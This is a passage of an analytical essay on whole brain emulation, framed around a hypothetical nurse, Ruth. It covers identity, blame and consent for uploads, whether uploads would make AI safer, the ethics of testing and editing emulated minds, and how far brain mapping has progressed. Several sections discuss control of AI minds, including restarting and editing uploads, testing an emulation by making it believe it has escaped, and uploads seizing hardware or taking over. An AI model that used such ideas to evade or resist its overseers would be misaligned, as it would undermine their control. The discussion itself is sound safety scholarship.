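Suppose that early in her career Ruth gave a patient the wrong drug and hid it, and the patient suffered lasting harm. Her upload remembers doing it and feels guilty, but it may not deserve blame. Parfit thinks someone could defensibly say that people are responsible for past crimes only if there is a deep fact of identity, beyond continuity of mind or body. He believes there is no such fact, so on that view nobody deserves punishment for anything. He thinks it equally defensible to say that psychological continuity is enough, in which case the upload is responsible for what Ruth did.

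He adds that guilt can fade as connectedness weakens. In his example, a ninety-year-old man who rightly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, because he has so few links to his younger self. On its first day, an upload would deserve as much blame as Ruth, because its links to her would be as strong as her links to herself the day before. After a century of experience, it might deserve much less blame. A fast upload would reach that point within weeks, though few victims would accept that as a reason for mercy.

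Branching makes it even harder to decide on a punishment. If a murderer is sentenced to ten years and then becomes two uploads, imprisoning both for ten years produces twenty years of punishment for one crime. Dividing the sentence between them would let a criminal escape almost all of it by making a thousand copies. Parfit's theory doesn't settle which option to choose. Measures that protect the public are easier to justify, since a copy of a homicidal maniac is also a homicidal maniac, even if the copy hasn't killed anyone.

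Ruth's upload can decide what to do about the patient without settling whether it is guilty. It knows why he became ill and may be the only one who does. That gives it a reason to tell him, just as a daughter who found a confession among her dead mother's papers would have a reason to pass it on.

### Consent before the scan

Ruth will have to sign forms before anyone scans her, perhaps agreeing to tests, a job or a limit on how many copies the company may make. If the upload will be Ruth, she is making arrangements for herself, as she would before an operation. Patients can usually withdraw from treatment they agreed to, so the upload should be able to withdraw her consent. If the upload will be someone else, Ruth is more like a parent consenting for a child who doesn't yet exist, and she can properly agree only to what is in the upload's interests.

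Both theories support asking the upload for consent as soon as it can answer, and stopping if it refuses. The engineers can't apply this rule to the decision to create it, or to anything else they do before it can reply.

The risk of abuse is greatest when a non-destructive scan leaves the original alive. Ruth could sign away fifty years of her upload's labour and keep the fee herself. Before the scan, she might expect to wake up as either the original or the upload, and so negotiate the terms carefully. Someone who was sure she would wake up only in her own body would have much less reason to read the contract.

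### What people who preserve brains believe

People who preserve bodies and brains in the hope that someone will revive them already have to take a position on whether an upload is the same person. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people working in this field to complete a questionnaire in spring 2025, and 22 did. On average, the respondents gave whole brain emulation a 62 per cent chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, which was higher than their estimates for two other proposed methods.

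The researchers also asked whether an emulation made as well as possible would be a revival. Respondents were to imagine it happening to themselves or, if they didn't want preservation, to someone they knew who had signed up. Sixteen of the 22 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards thinking it would be revival and would allow the person's experience to continue, including 13 (59 per cent) who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned towards thinking it would not be revival, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not. One was unsure.

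Philosophers are more doubtful. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, and 31 per cent towards the view that they die. In a 2020 survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent chose death. On uploading itself, about 27 per cent in the 2020 survey chose survival and about 54 per cent chose death.

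The practitioners' answers are weak evidence about what would happen to Ruth. Only 22 took part, recruited through a conference and professional contacts, and people who doubt that preservation can save anyone are less likely to work in the field. The question also asked about revival and the continuation of experience together, so someone who thought the upload would be a new person with an unbroken stream of memories had no clear way to say so.

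One respondent said that "identity is as identity does", and that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic afterwards. An upload's claim to have survived is therefore no evidence that it has, since a new person with the original's opinions would say the same thing. The respondent expected uploads of people with philosophical doubts to be distressed to learn that they were running on a machine, unless they had come to terms with the possibility beforehand. If Ruth believes that the scan will kill her, a faithful upload will wake up believing that Ruth is dead. It will then have to decide whether to keep promises that it remembers making but thinks someone else made.

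## Whether uploads would be a safe form of AI

Some researchers hope that uploads would treat people better than other powerful AI systems would, because uploads would start with human values.

These researchers are trying to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want or value. Nobody has written those values down completely. If programmers told a powerful machine only to make people smile, it might fill the world with fake smiles, and a longer instruction would probably leave other gaps. Engineers who copied Ruth would not have to define honesty or kindness, because she already has both.

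### Starting from a human mind

Bostrom calls this approach augmentation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Designers would start with a creature whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists augmentation among four ways to shape an AI's motives. The other three are specifying its values directly, giving it such limited goals that it has no reason to interfere with most of the world, and giving it a procedure for working out what people value.

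One member of the reading group preferred an engineered AI, because its makers could trace its values and safeguards through its design, which nobody could do with a brain. That would be an advantage if programmers wrote out the AI's goals, but today's developers mostly train neural networks instead, and they find those networks hard to interpret too.

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, about joint work with Carl Shulman, treats uploads as a stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. She doesn't expect a world of uploads to last. If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can design it faster, so they would eventually either build it or permanently stop the research. She thinks they would probably have a better chance than biological people of building it safely.

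One reason is time. Suppose a country is four years ahead of its rivals, as Salamon says the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its uploads run 1,000 times faster than people. Before any rival caught up, they would have:

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years of thinking

They could spend that time designing safeguards. If Hanson is right that uploads become inflexible within a few centuries, no single mind could do all the work, so it would have to pass from one copy to another.

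Uploads might also find it easier to keep track of the AI they were building. Faster computers would speed up their own thinking along with any experimental program, so the program would never seem to them to get faster. Salamon adds in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that uploads would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour theoretical understanding over brute force.

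Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares uploads with AI designed from scratch and AI that borrows some features of the brain. He argues that as AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe and then safer, which he plots as a J-shaped curve. Partly brain-like AI is messy, so it is hard to give it the values we choose, and it has no compassion. An upload may be even messier, but it has the compassion of the person it was copied from.

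Eth also thinks that mistakes with uploads would be less dangerous. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. None of the world's billions of human-level minds has taken it over. He expects that AI designed from scratch would improve itself much faster than uploads would, leaving people less time to stop it. His point about psychiatry is weaker than it looks, because psychiatrists know how human minds go wrong, and a badly copied mind might go wrong in new ways.

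Bostrom objected that uploads might only add a danger. AI designed from scratch will ultimately be more powerful, so people will have to survive its arrival whether or not uploads come first. Eth replies that uploads could make its arrival safer. Let *U* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when uploads arrive, *A* the chance of then avoiding it when designed AI arrives, and *B* the chance of avoiding it if designed AI arrives without uploads. Uploads should come first if:

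*U* × *A* > *B*

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the left side is 0.72, which is above 0.6, so uploads should come first. If uploads raised *A* only to 0.65, the left side would be 0.585, which is below 0.6, and Bostrom would be right.

### How much an upload would care about its original

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) uses uploading to argue that a more intelligent mind can be aligned with a less intelligent one. Its author, who expects that he and his own upload would be fond of each other, makes two claims:

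- **Weak upload sufficiency:** A typical upload cares at least a little about its original. Even if it controlled the world, it would protect the original and would not want a successor to kill her.
- **Strong upload sufficiency:** An upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original. It could even act purely on what the original wanted before the upload, without giving its own welfare any special weight.

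He is confident of the weak claim, provided nobody mistreats the upload, for example by running it so fast that it goes insane. He thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people but not everyone. He also suspects that an upload would usually drift until only the weak claim was true of it, and that it would have to keep studying the original to prevent this.

The weak claim seems plausible for Ruth, since her upload would remember being her and would love the same people. But both claims concern only the original. A dictator's upload could satisfy them by serving the dictator perfectly, even while enslaving everyone else. The author advocates aligning each AI with one person, and doesn't believe there is a single set of "human values" that an AI could serve. On his view, an upload's safety for the rest of humanity depends on whose upload it is and who else has one.

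He also proposes a way to approach uploading without scanning a whole brain. A program would learn to predict what a person does with help from recordings of their brain. The trainers would start with recordings recent enough to make prediction easy, then supply older and older ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being them, so training might produce a clever actor with aims of its own. The author hopes that enough brain data would make copying the person the easiest way to predict them, but nobody has shown that it would.

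### Human values include selfishness and cruelty

*3. Uploading*, an online essay on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned with people because people are not aligned with one another. Joseph Stalin had human desires, and his rule was catastrophic for the people under it. If people could always trust one another, they would not need locks or police.

The essay distinguishes having human desires from caring about other people's desires. Ruth and her upload both want to live in her house, and this shared desire makes them rivals. A fully aligned AI, in the essay's sense, would want nothing for itself and would stay alive only to keep helping others. No human, not even a devoted parent, is that selfless.

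This standard is stricter than most jobs require. Nurses want wages and time with their families, and their patients are still reasonably safe. But colleagues can report nurses and the law can punish them, and uploads might escape both.

A reader of the 2025 post listed several kinds of people whose uploads would be dangerous even if the copying were perfect. They included a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and some of the reader's own ancestors, who were free to worship as they liked but emigrated to found communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A test for psychopathy might identify the chief executive, but the ancestors would probably pass it, since they may have been kind to their neighbours and sincerely believed that they were saving souls.

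The author replied that a few wicked uploads would be a much smaller risk than the unaligned AI that people already face. This may be true, and it would be a reason to prefer uploads to unaligned AI, but uploads could still be unsafe.

### Decency without restraint

*3. Uploading* points out that very few autocrats have governed for the good of their citizens, but adds that they may be a biased sample. If power corrupts decent people, it could corrupt Ruth's upload. But ruthless people may simply be more likely to seize power, in which case the history of dictators is weak evidence about how Ruth, a nurse who never wanted power, would use it.

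Hereditary monarchs are a somewhat better test because they did not have to seize power. Some were conscientious and others murderous. But even an absolute monarch needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, whereas an upload with thousands of loyal copies would not need anyone else's help.

Uploads would also be in danger from one another. The essay describes a person who uploads early, raises their IQ to 1,000, and then meets someone with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. It concludes that uploads need a police force and courts run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest of them. This reverses the original proposal, because people would have to solve alignment before they could safely upload anyone, so uploading would not help those who turned to it because alignment seemed too hard.

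Biological people could abuse their power over uploads too. Another reader of the 2025 post feared people would run uploads on private servers and secretly do whatever they liked to them. The reader doubted that governments would keep defending uploads' rights, because uploads on a private server couldn't threaten to overthrow a government that ignored them, as citizens can. The author thought people would make detailed plans once uploading looked practical.

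### What researchers would produce first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true upload could be very helpful. It objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way:

1. Some features of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before a whole one.
2. Some of those parts contribute to human intelligence, and copying them could make other AI more capable.
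3. AI developers are good at finding uses for such discoveries and would get hold of them.
4. A partial emulation would not have a person's values.
5. Research that stopped partway would therefore speed up dangerous AI without producing an upload to help control it.

The author thinks it would be great to solve the whole problem but quite bad to solve anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of it. Secrecy would probably not help, because a sealed project would struggle to do so much science alone, and its methods could still leak. Researchers also could not avoid the danger by copying brains without learning how they work. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of one, and the shortcuts that might make copying practical all involve learning how some part of the brain works.

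Supporters of uploading doubt that the research would help AI developers much. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that it might not, because emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. This argument is good if a scan captures nearly everything, but weaker if engineers have to work out the brain's learning rules to fill the gaps, because AI developers might want those rules too.

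One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed with the essay but thought that mapping whole-brain connectomes would do more good than harm. The author has some sympathy with this view and acknowledges that AI research seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far. Companies already build very capable AI without copying brains, so a partial emulation would speed them up only if it supplied something their systems lacked.

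The objection can change the result of Eth's comparison. Suppose that pursuing uploads has a probability *q* of producing partly brain-like AI first, and that people would then have a chance *N* of avoiding catastrophe. Pursuing uploads is the safer policy only if:

(1 − *q*) × *U* × *A* + *q* × *N* > *B*

With the earlier figures and an invented *N* of 0.3, pursuing uploads stops being safer once *q* exceeds about 29 per cent. Eth recognises this danger and recommends speeding up uploading only in ways that don't speed up partly brain-like AI as much. Salamon says she is most uncertain whether anyone could do this, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would help with both.

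Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They think it would be safer for uploads to come sooner, while computers are slower, because the effects would be more gradual. This conflicts with Salamon's argument about lead time, which requires plenty of fast hardware. If uploads ran fast enough for a careful team to fit 4,000 years of designing safeguards into four years, everyone else would have only those four years to react to what the team did.

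They suggest, less confidently, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more uploads at the start. Presumably many people would already have been scanned when researchers learned how to run the scans, so the first uploads would not all be copies of one person.

The safety of uploading also depends on computer security. If computing time is easy to steal, an upload or its owner could seize enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, and uploading would be much more likely to destabilise international politics. Eckersley and Sandberg think that open research would make uploading safer if computers can be secured, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness. Someone worried about partial emulations would lean towards secrecy, since open research would give AI developers every partial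 result.

### Choosing whom to copy

If an upload inherits the original's faults, one precaution is to choose the original carefully. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) set out how to pick the first person to upload, and compare the choice with the selection of the first American astronauts and of donors for the Human Genome Project.

Candidates would have to be volunteers between 21 and 65 who fully understood the risks. They should be happy with their lives, compassionate, and more concerned with other people's welfare than with power. The paper excludes anyone with a significant brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for a violent crime. It also excludes the project's researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

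Applicants would first submit basic information and an essay. Those who remained would take a series of personality tests, long enough to discourage the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they behaved when they were not trying to impress anyone.

That last hope is optimistic. The paper describes the prize as a form of immortality, and the finalists would know that the researchers were watching, so a patient manipulator could behave well for a year. Even an honest candidate could not show how they would behave with a thousand copies of themselves and nobody to stop them.

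Ruth is within the age limits and would do well on compassion, but the paper's criteria also favor people who are passive and avoid conflict, and she reports errors and argues with surgeons. An upload that hated conflict might be less likely to start a rebellion, but also less likely to refuse a cruel order.

The choice of whom to upload would also be political. Eth expects public debate to favour people who are more ethical than average, because more voters would want to upload someone better than themselves than would want to upload someone worse. Competition for profitable workers could outweigh this preference. When someone suggested that the first uploads should be good philosophers, a critic of the 2025 post pointed out that philosophers are much more likely than other people to be atheists. Many religious people would object to being represented by them.

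### Uploading many people

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that they could design safeguards and limit the damage if one of them behaved badly. The 2025 post suggests uploading more than ten people once the technology has passed tests, and eventually perhaps everyone. The decent majority would then enforce rules against the rest, as people do now.

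A larger group is more likely to contain a dangerous person but less likely to be controlled by one. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants are dangerous and that the selectors reject 90 per cent of those, along with 10 per cent of everyone else. The proportion of dangerous people among those accepted is:

(0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0023

One upload would therefore have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. With ten uploads, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 2 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 20 per cent. But if all hundred were about equally powerful, the other ninety-nine could probably restrain one dangerous upload.

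This safeguard works best if the uploads' faults are independent. If power corrupts nearly everyone, the majority will be corrupt too. If the selection process favours people who avoid conflict, the whole group may be too timid to confront a bully.

The group also has to stay roughly equal, which would be difficult if uploads were easy to copy. *3. Uploading* proposes that a biological person and all their copies share a single vote. This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but it wouldn't stop them from using copies to win a war.

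A reader of the 2025 post also objected that a company that used only faithful uploads would have to compete with one that redesigned its minds, for example by giving them a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The second company's minds might be far more capable and no longer human. The author replied that laws could forbid reckless changes, or that careful companies could start with an advantage and keep it.

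### Restarting and editing copies

Salamon describes another way to control uploads. Their owners could keep restarting them from a saved state, as Shulman's superorganisms would, to prevent their goals from changing. They could also test the same mind repeatedly, then give it a narrow role in a larger system. She compares this with the panopticon, a prison designed to let guards watch every inmate, and acknowledges that moral objections might prevent it.

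Restarting an upload would erase what it had learned, including any moral lessons. Ruth's upload might meet a patient who persuaded it that some comforting lies are kind. If its owners restarted it that night, they would erase that lesson along with any drift. If they kept restarting it, it would always hold the opinions Ruth had at sixty, even those she might later have changed.

Editing would go further by altering the upload's mind directly. One commenter on *3. Uploading* thought that scientists who could read and change every part of an emulated brain might make it far safer than an artificial neural network. The commenter called the idea dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Salamon warns that edited minds can "become inhuman fast". A member of the *Superintelligence 14* reading group similarly reasoned from the effects of brain injuries that altering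 an upload's abilities might destabilise its self-control.

### The wrongs of making a mind safe

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if an AI's interests matter morally, making it safe could easily wrong it. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company called OpenMind creates in about 2080. OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers instead of uploading one person, so Emma's mind is incoherent at first. The company adjusts it by trial and error until she can think clearly.

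OpenMind then has to find out what Emma wants. It places her in virtual worlds, convinces her that she has escaped and offers her chances to harm people. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, changes her mind and tests her again. Copies of her experience about 10 billion years of life in the final round of testing, and OpenMind then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment:

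| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma |
|---|---|
| Creation | Brings her into existence to be useful, knowing that she will suffer |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her |
| Suffering | Causes her fear, loneliness and grief |
| Deception | Lies to her about where she is and what is real |
| Brainwashing | Replaces beliefs and goals that it dislikes |
| Surveillance | Monitors her behaviour and thoughts without her consent |
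| Exploitation | Makes her work without fair pay or free agreement |
| Confinement | Prevents her from leaving, although she has done nothing wrong |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the rules that govern her |

OpenMind would also have to show that it had not wronged Emma in some other way. Her mind might be capable of kinds of suffering that no human could experience or imagine.

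OpenMind could say that Emma's life is good overall and that it could not have safely created her any other way. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't usually cancel wrongs. Someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that they once supported her pay rise. And no pleasure given to the final Emma could compensate the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

OpenMind could also say that if it slowed down, a less scrupulous rival would win the race. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse helps create the race, because every company that acts on it gives the others the same excuse.

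Their argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1 per cent, the 10 billion years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of experience that matters as much as a human's.

They think there is a strong presumption against creating powerful minds until someone has solved both problems, but they don't conclude that ethical alignment is impossible or that people should leave such minds unaligned. They tentatively suggest a moratorium or, if that is unrealistic, narrower bans, more research, legal protections, and a tax that rises with the evidence that an AI's interests matter and with how badly its owner treats it.

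Ruth's upload would escape some of Emma's treatment because it would start with a coherent mind and settled values. Engineers would not need to build its character by trial and error, and if they trusted it as they trusted Ruth, they would have no reason to brainwash it. But they would still want to know how it behaved with great power. To test this, they would have to offer it power that it believed was real, which means deceiving and confining it. The upload could not give fully informed consent to any test that relied on its ignorance.

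### Servants who want to serve

OpenMind might try to avoid wronging Emma by making her glad of her treatment. Schwitzgebel and Garza test this idea in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* with an imaginary machine called Sun Probe. Sun Probe is conscious and as intelligent as a person, and its makers built it to want to dive into the sun and send back scientific data until it dissolves. It knows they gave it this desire and is delighted to have it. As it falls, it feels intense pleasure and believes it has freely chosen to die for its deepest values.

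Nobody forces Sun Probe to do anything, yet many people feel its makers have done something wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that an AI whose interests matter as much as a human's should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. In their view, a machine that would happily die for a trivial purpose doesn't value its own life enough. Schwitzgebel goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025). He thinks self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, against severe oppression, and he compares a class of delighted AI servants to a race of slaves.

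Some members of the *Superintelligence 14* reading group disagreed. One argued that every mind gets its basic drives from somewhere, and that drives chosen by a designer are not inherently worse than those produced by natural selection. Another asked whether people had wronged wolves by breeding them into dogs. A third thought that if it is wrong to create a willing servant, it must be worse to create an unwilling one and force it to serve.

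These replies are somewhat persuasive for Sun Probe, which had no earlier values for its makers to override, but much less so for an upload. The member who defended designed drives also said that subjugating a mind that already exists and would prefer to be free raises massive moral issues. If engineers edited Ruth's upload to want only to serve, they would override the wishes of a mind that remembers wanting to see its daughter on Sundays.

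Bradley and Saad add that Emma could not consent in advance to the process that made her willing, because she had no settled mind before it began. Ruth already has a settled mind, so she could agree to the editing before her scan. But if her upload woke up and objected, its makers could get its agreement only by first editing out the objection.

### Safer by becoming someone else

The case for uploads is that engineers could copy human values without defining them. Editing an upload for safety gives up that advantage, because engineers would have to decide which values to change and define their replacements. They would also be making these changes in a brain they don't fully understand.

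Suppose a hospital wants to make the upload of Ruth, a nurse, safer by removing its willingness to defy managers. Ruth has always reported errors, including some that her managers would have preferred to keep quiet. After the edit, the upload might still believe that patients deserve the truth, but say nothing when a manager told it to. The upload would be more obedient, but patients who trusted it because it was a copy of Ruth would be mistaken.

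Each further change would make Ruth's record weaker evidence about how the upload would behave. Her forty years of honesty are a good reason to trust an exact copy in situations like those she has faced. They give much less reason to trust a version with a different attitude to authority, and almost none to trust one whose makers had also removed its anger and its wish for a life of its own. Such a mind might be safer than Ruth, but people would need new evidence of that, just as they would with an AI designed from scratch.

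Some edits would be more like medical treatment. If the scan had damaged Ruth's capacity for guilt, repairing it would make the upload more like her, and she would presumably have wanted that. But the engineers would need to know how much guilt she used to feel. If they gave the upload more than that as a precaution, they would be designing a new conscience.

People could instead leave the upload's values alone and limit its power by running it at human speed, forbidding further copies and making it obey the same laws as everyone else. Ruth could reasonably accept such limits before her scan, and they would wrong the upload much less than Emma's treatment wronged her. Ruth's upload would then be about as safe as Ruth, but it would no longer have thousands of years to make other AI safe.

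## Why the problem is treated as belonging to the distant future

Most people who write about uploading assume it will be many decades before anyone has to ask whether an upload kept the original person's moral views. They have three reasons. The technology to make an upload doesn't exist, many researchers expect other advanced AI to arrive long before it does, and nobody could yet tell whether an upload had copied the person accurately. One of these reasons could weaken while the others still hold. Cheaper microscopes would bring uploads nearer without helping anyone to check them, and a sudden advance in AI could make the wait much shorter than most forecasts suggest.

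### How much of a brain researchers can map

Researchers have complete wiring maps of the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. Zanichelli and colleagues list proofread maps of a female fly's brain and a male fly's whole central nervous system. Mapping a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years, even with help from AI and proofreaders around the world, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine*.

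In mammals, researchers have mapped only samples of the brain. The largest dense map of a mouse brain, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, or about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. A map of Ruth's brain would take more than a million such samples.

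Recording a brain at work is harder still. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart from its neighbours. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. These recordings last minutes or hours, and most sample too slowly to catch individual spikes. The most neurons recorded in a mouse is about a million, or roughly 1 per cent of its brain.

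Zanichelli and colleagues expect brain mapping to stay ahead of recording neural activity. Researchers can image a dead brain for as long as mapping takes, but recording requires a living brain, and light scatters before it gets far into the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will probably remain "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". Anyone planning to upload Ruth should expect to have a map of her brain and very little record of its activity, though they do not claim that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

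### Why a wiring map does not run

The worm shows that a brain's wiring map can fall far short of a working mind. Researchers have had the worm's map for decades, but Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that sceptics still ask why there is no convincing digital worm. The most advanced simulation reproduces basic crawling, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online memo. But it can't learn, because the strengths of its connections never change, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

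Fly models have done better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the fly's wiring map and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming, as Schons describes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. But every healthy fly feeds and grooms, so the experiment couldn't show whether a map preserves what one fly has learned, which is much closer to what Ruth's upload would need.

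A map shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs to know how strongly each one affects the next. Even a recording may not supply this. Imagine, much too simply, that one of Ruth's neurons makes her patient, and that it receives signals from two others. Neuron A fires when someone is in distress, and neuron B fires when a colleague is watching. If *a* and *b* are their firing rates and *w*_A and *w*_B are the strengths of their connections, the patience neuron responds at a rate *r*:

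*r* = *w*_A × *a* + *w*_B × *b*

Suppose a colleague happened to be present whenever a patient was in distress during the recording, so that *a* and *b* were always equal. The equation then becomes:

*r* = (*w*_A + *w*_B) × *a*

The recording shows only the sum of the two strengths. If the sum is 10, strengths of 9 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as strengths of 1 and 9. One pair would make the upload patient with anyone in distress, and the other mainly when someone is watching.

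Researchers can settle the matter in animals by switching on neuron A alone with optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that light controls them. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such experiments essential because passive recordings often leave a model's numbers undetermined. Nobody could run them on every neuron in Ruth's brain, so engineers would have to rely on clues such as the size of each synapse.

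Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating about five minutes of brain time took some ten hours. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Another team simulated nearly ten million neurons of mouse cortex on a Japanese supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They built their model from databases of mouse cells and connections, not from a scan of one mouse.

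### What a human map would cost

The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. At that price, a human map would cost:

86 billion neurons × $1 = $86 billion

This would pay for only the map, not for recordings, models or the computers to run them. At today's $100 per neuron, the map would cost $8.6 trillion.

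The projection is ambitious. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 in about 40 years, or halved roughly every five and a half years. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, it would have to halve every nine months, which could happen only if new methods replaced the old ones.

Estimates for the mouse show how much time and money the new methods might save. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total is about $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons now thinks the map could take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

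Nearly all of the difference comes from proofreading. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can image it. Protein "barcodes" then give neurons different colours, which makes their branches easier to follow. Google's PATHFINDER software can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse's brain has a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, so at that rate the checking would take:

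440 × 10⁹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 6.5 million hours

About 150 copies of the process, running day and night, could finish in five years. This is feasible, but nobody has done it, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a mouse brain map to take another 10 to 15 years.

Multiplying by the number of neurons may also underestimate the cost of a human map. Microscopes have to image the brain's whole volume, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but about 2,400 times the volume. If cost rises with volume, Schons's $100 million for the mouse becomes $240 billion for a human. The 2026 memo puts the imaging at perhaps $4 billion, but this assumes fast microscopes that don't yet produce sharp enough pictures. These estimates differ by a factor of sixty, so they are a poor guide to when anyone will be able to afford the work.

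### When researchers expect an emulation

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years (*Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Scientific American), but none had been built by 2019.

For *What are memories made of* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024, some of whom study the physical basis of memory. For a worm, a mouse and a human, participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one. The median answers for a human were 2075, 2125 and 2200.

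The date of 2125 is approximate. Participants chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so anyone expecting an emulation between about 2110 and 2137 would have picked 2125. Only about 7 per cent of those invited from the larger group responded, along with 12 per cent of the memory researchers invited. One of the survey's authors works for a foundation concerned with preserving people after death. But the invitation said only that the survey was about memory, so it probably didn't attract uploading enthusiasts in particular.

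People who work on emulation are more optimistic. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within "the next few decades". The 2026 memo quotes his more detailed estimate, which puts a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He adds that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also said human emulation was probably a few decades away.

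| Forecast | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median answers | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |
| Schons | Fruit fly or young fish, "within years" | 2030s, perhaps ten years later | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute | Fruit fly and zebrafish, in three to eight years | No date | A few decades away |

The Allen Institute therefore expects a digital fly brain, with 140,000 neurons, at least ten years before the neuroscientists' median date for a digital worm brain, with 300. Schons led the 2025 report and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote it, so the two optimistic forecasts are not independent. The forecasters may also disagree about what they are predicting. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the original. Zanichelli and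 colleagues set a lower minimum in the online edition of their report, requiring nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, several types of cell, at least a simple model of each neuron, and enough speed to follow spikes.

Their minimum doesn't include learning, so a human emulation could meet it in the late 2040s and still be unable to remember a conversation. The memo's author says expert forecasts are generally about simulating a brain for a few seconds, and thinks Schons has in mind a generic human brain, not a copy of one person's. On that reading, an upload with Ruth's moral outlook would come later than any of the dates for humans in the table.

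### Why other AI may come first

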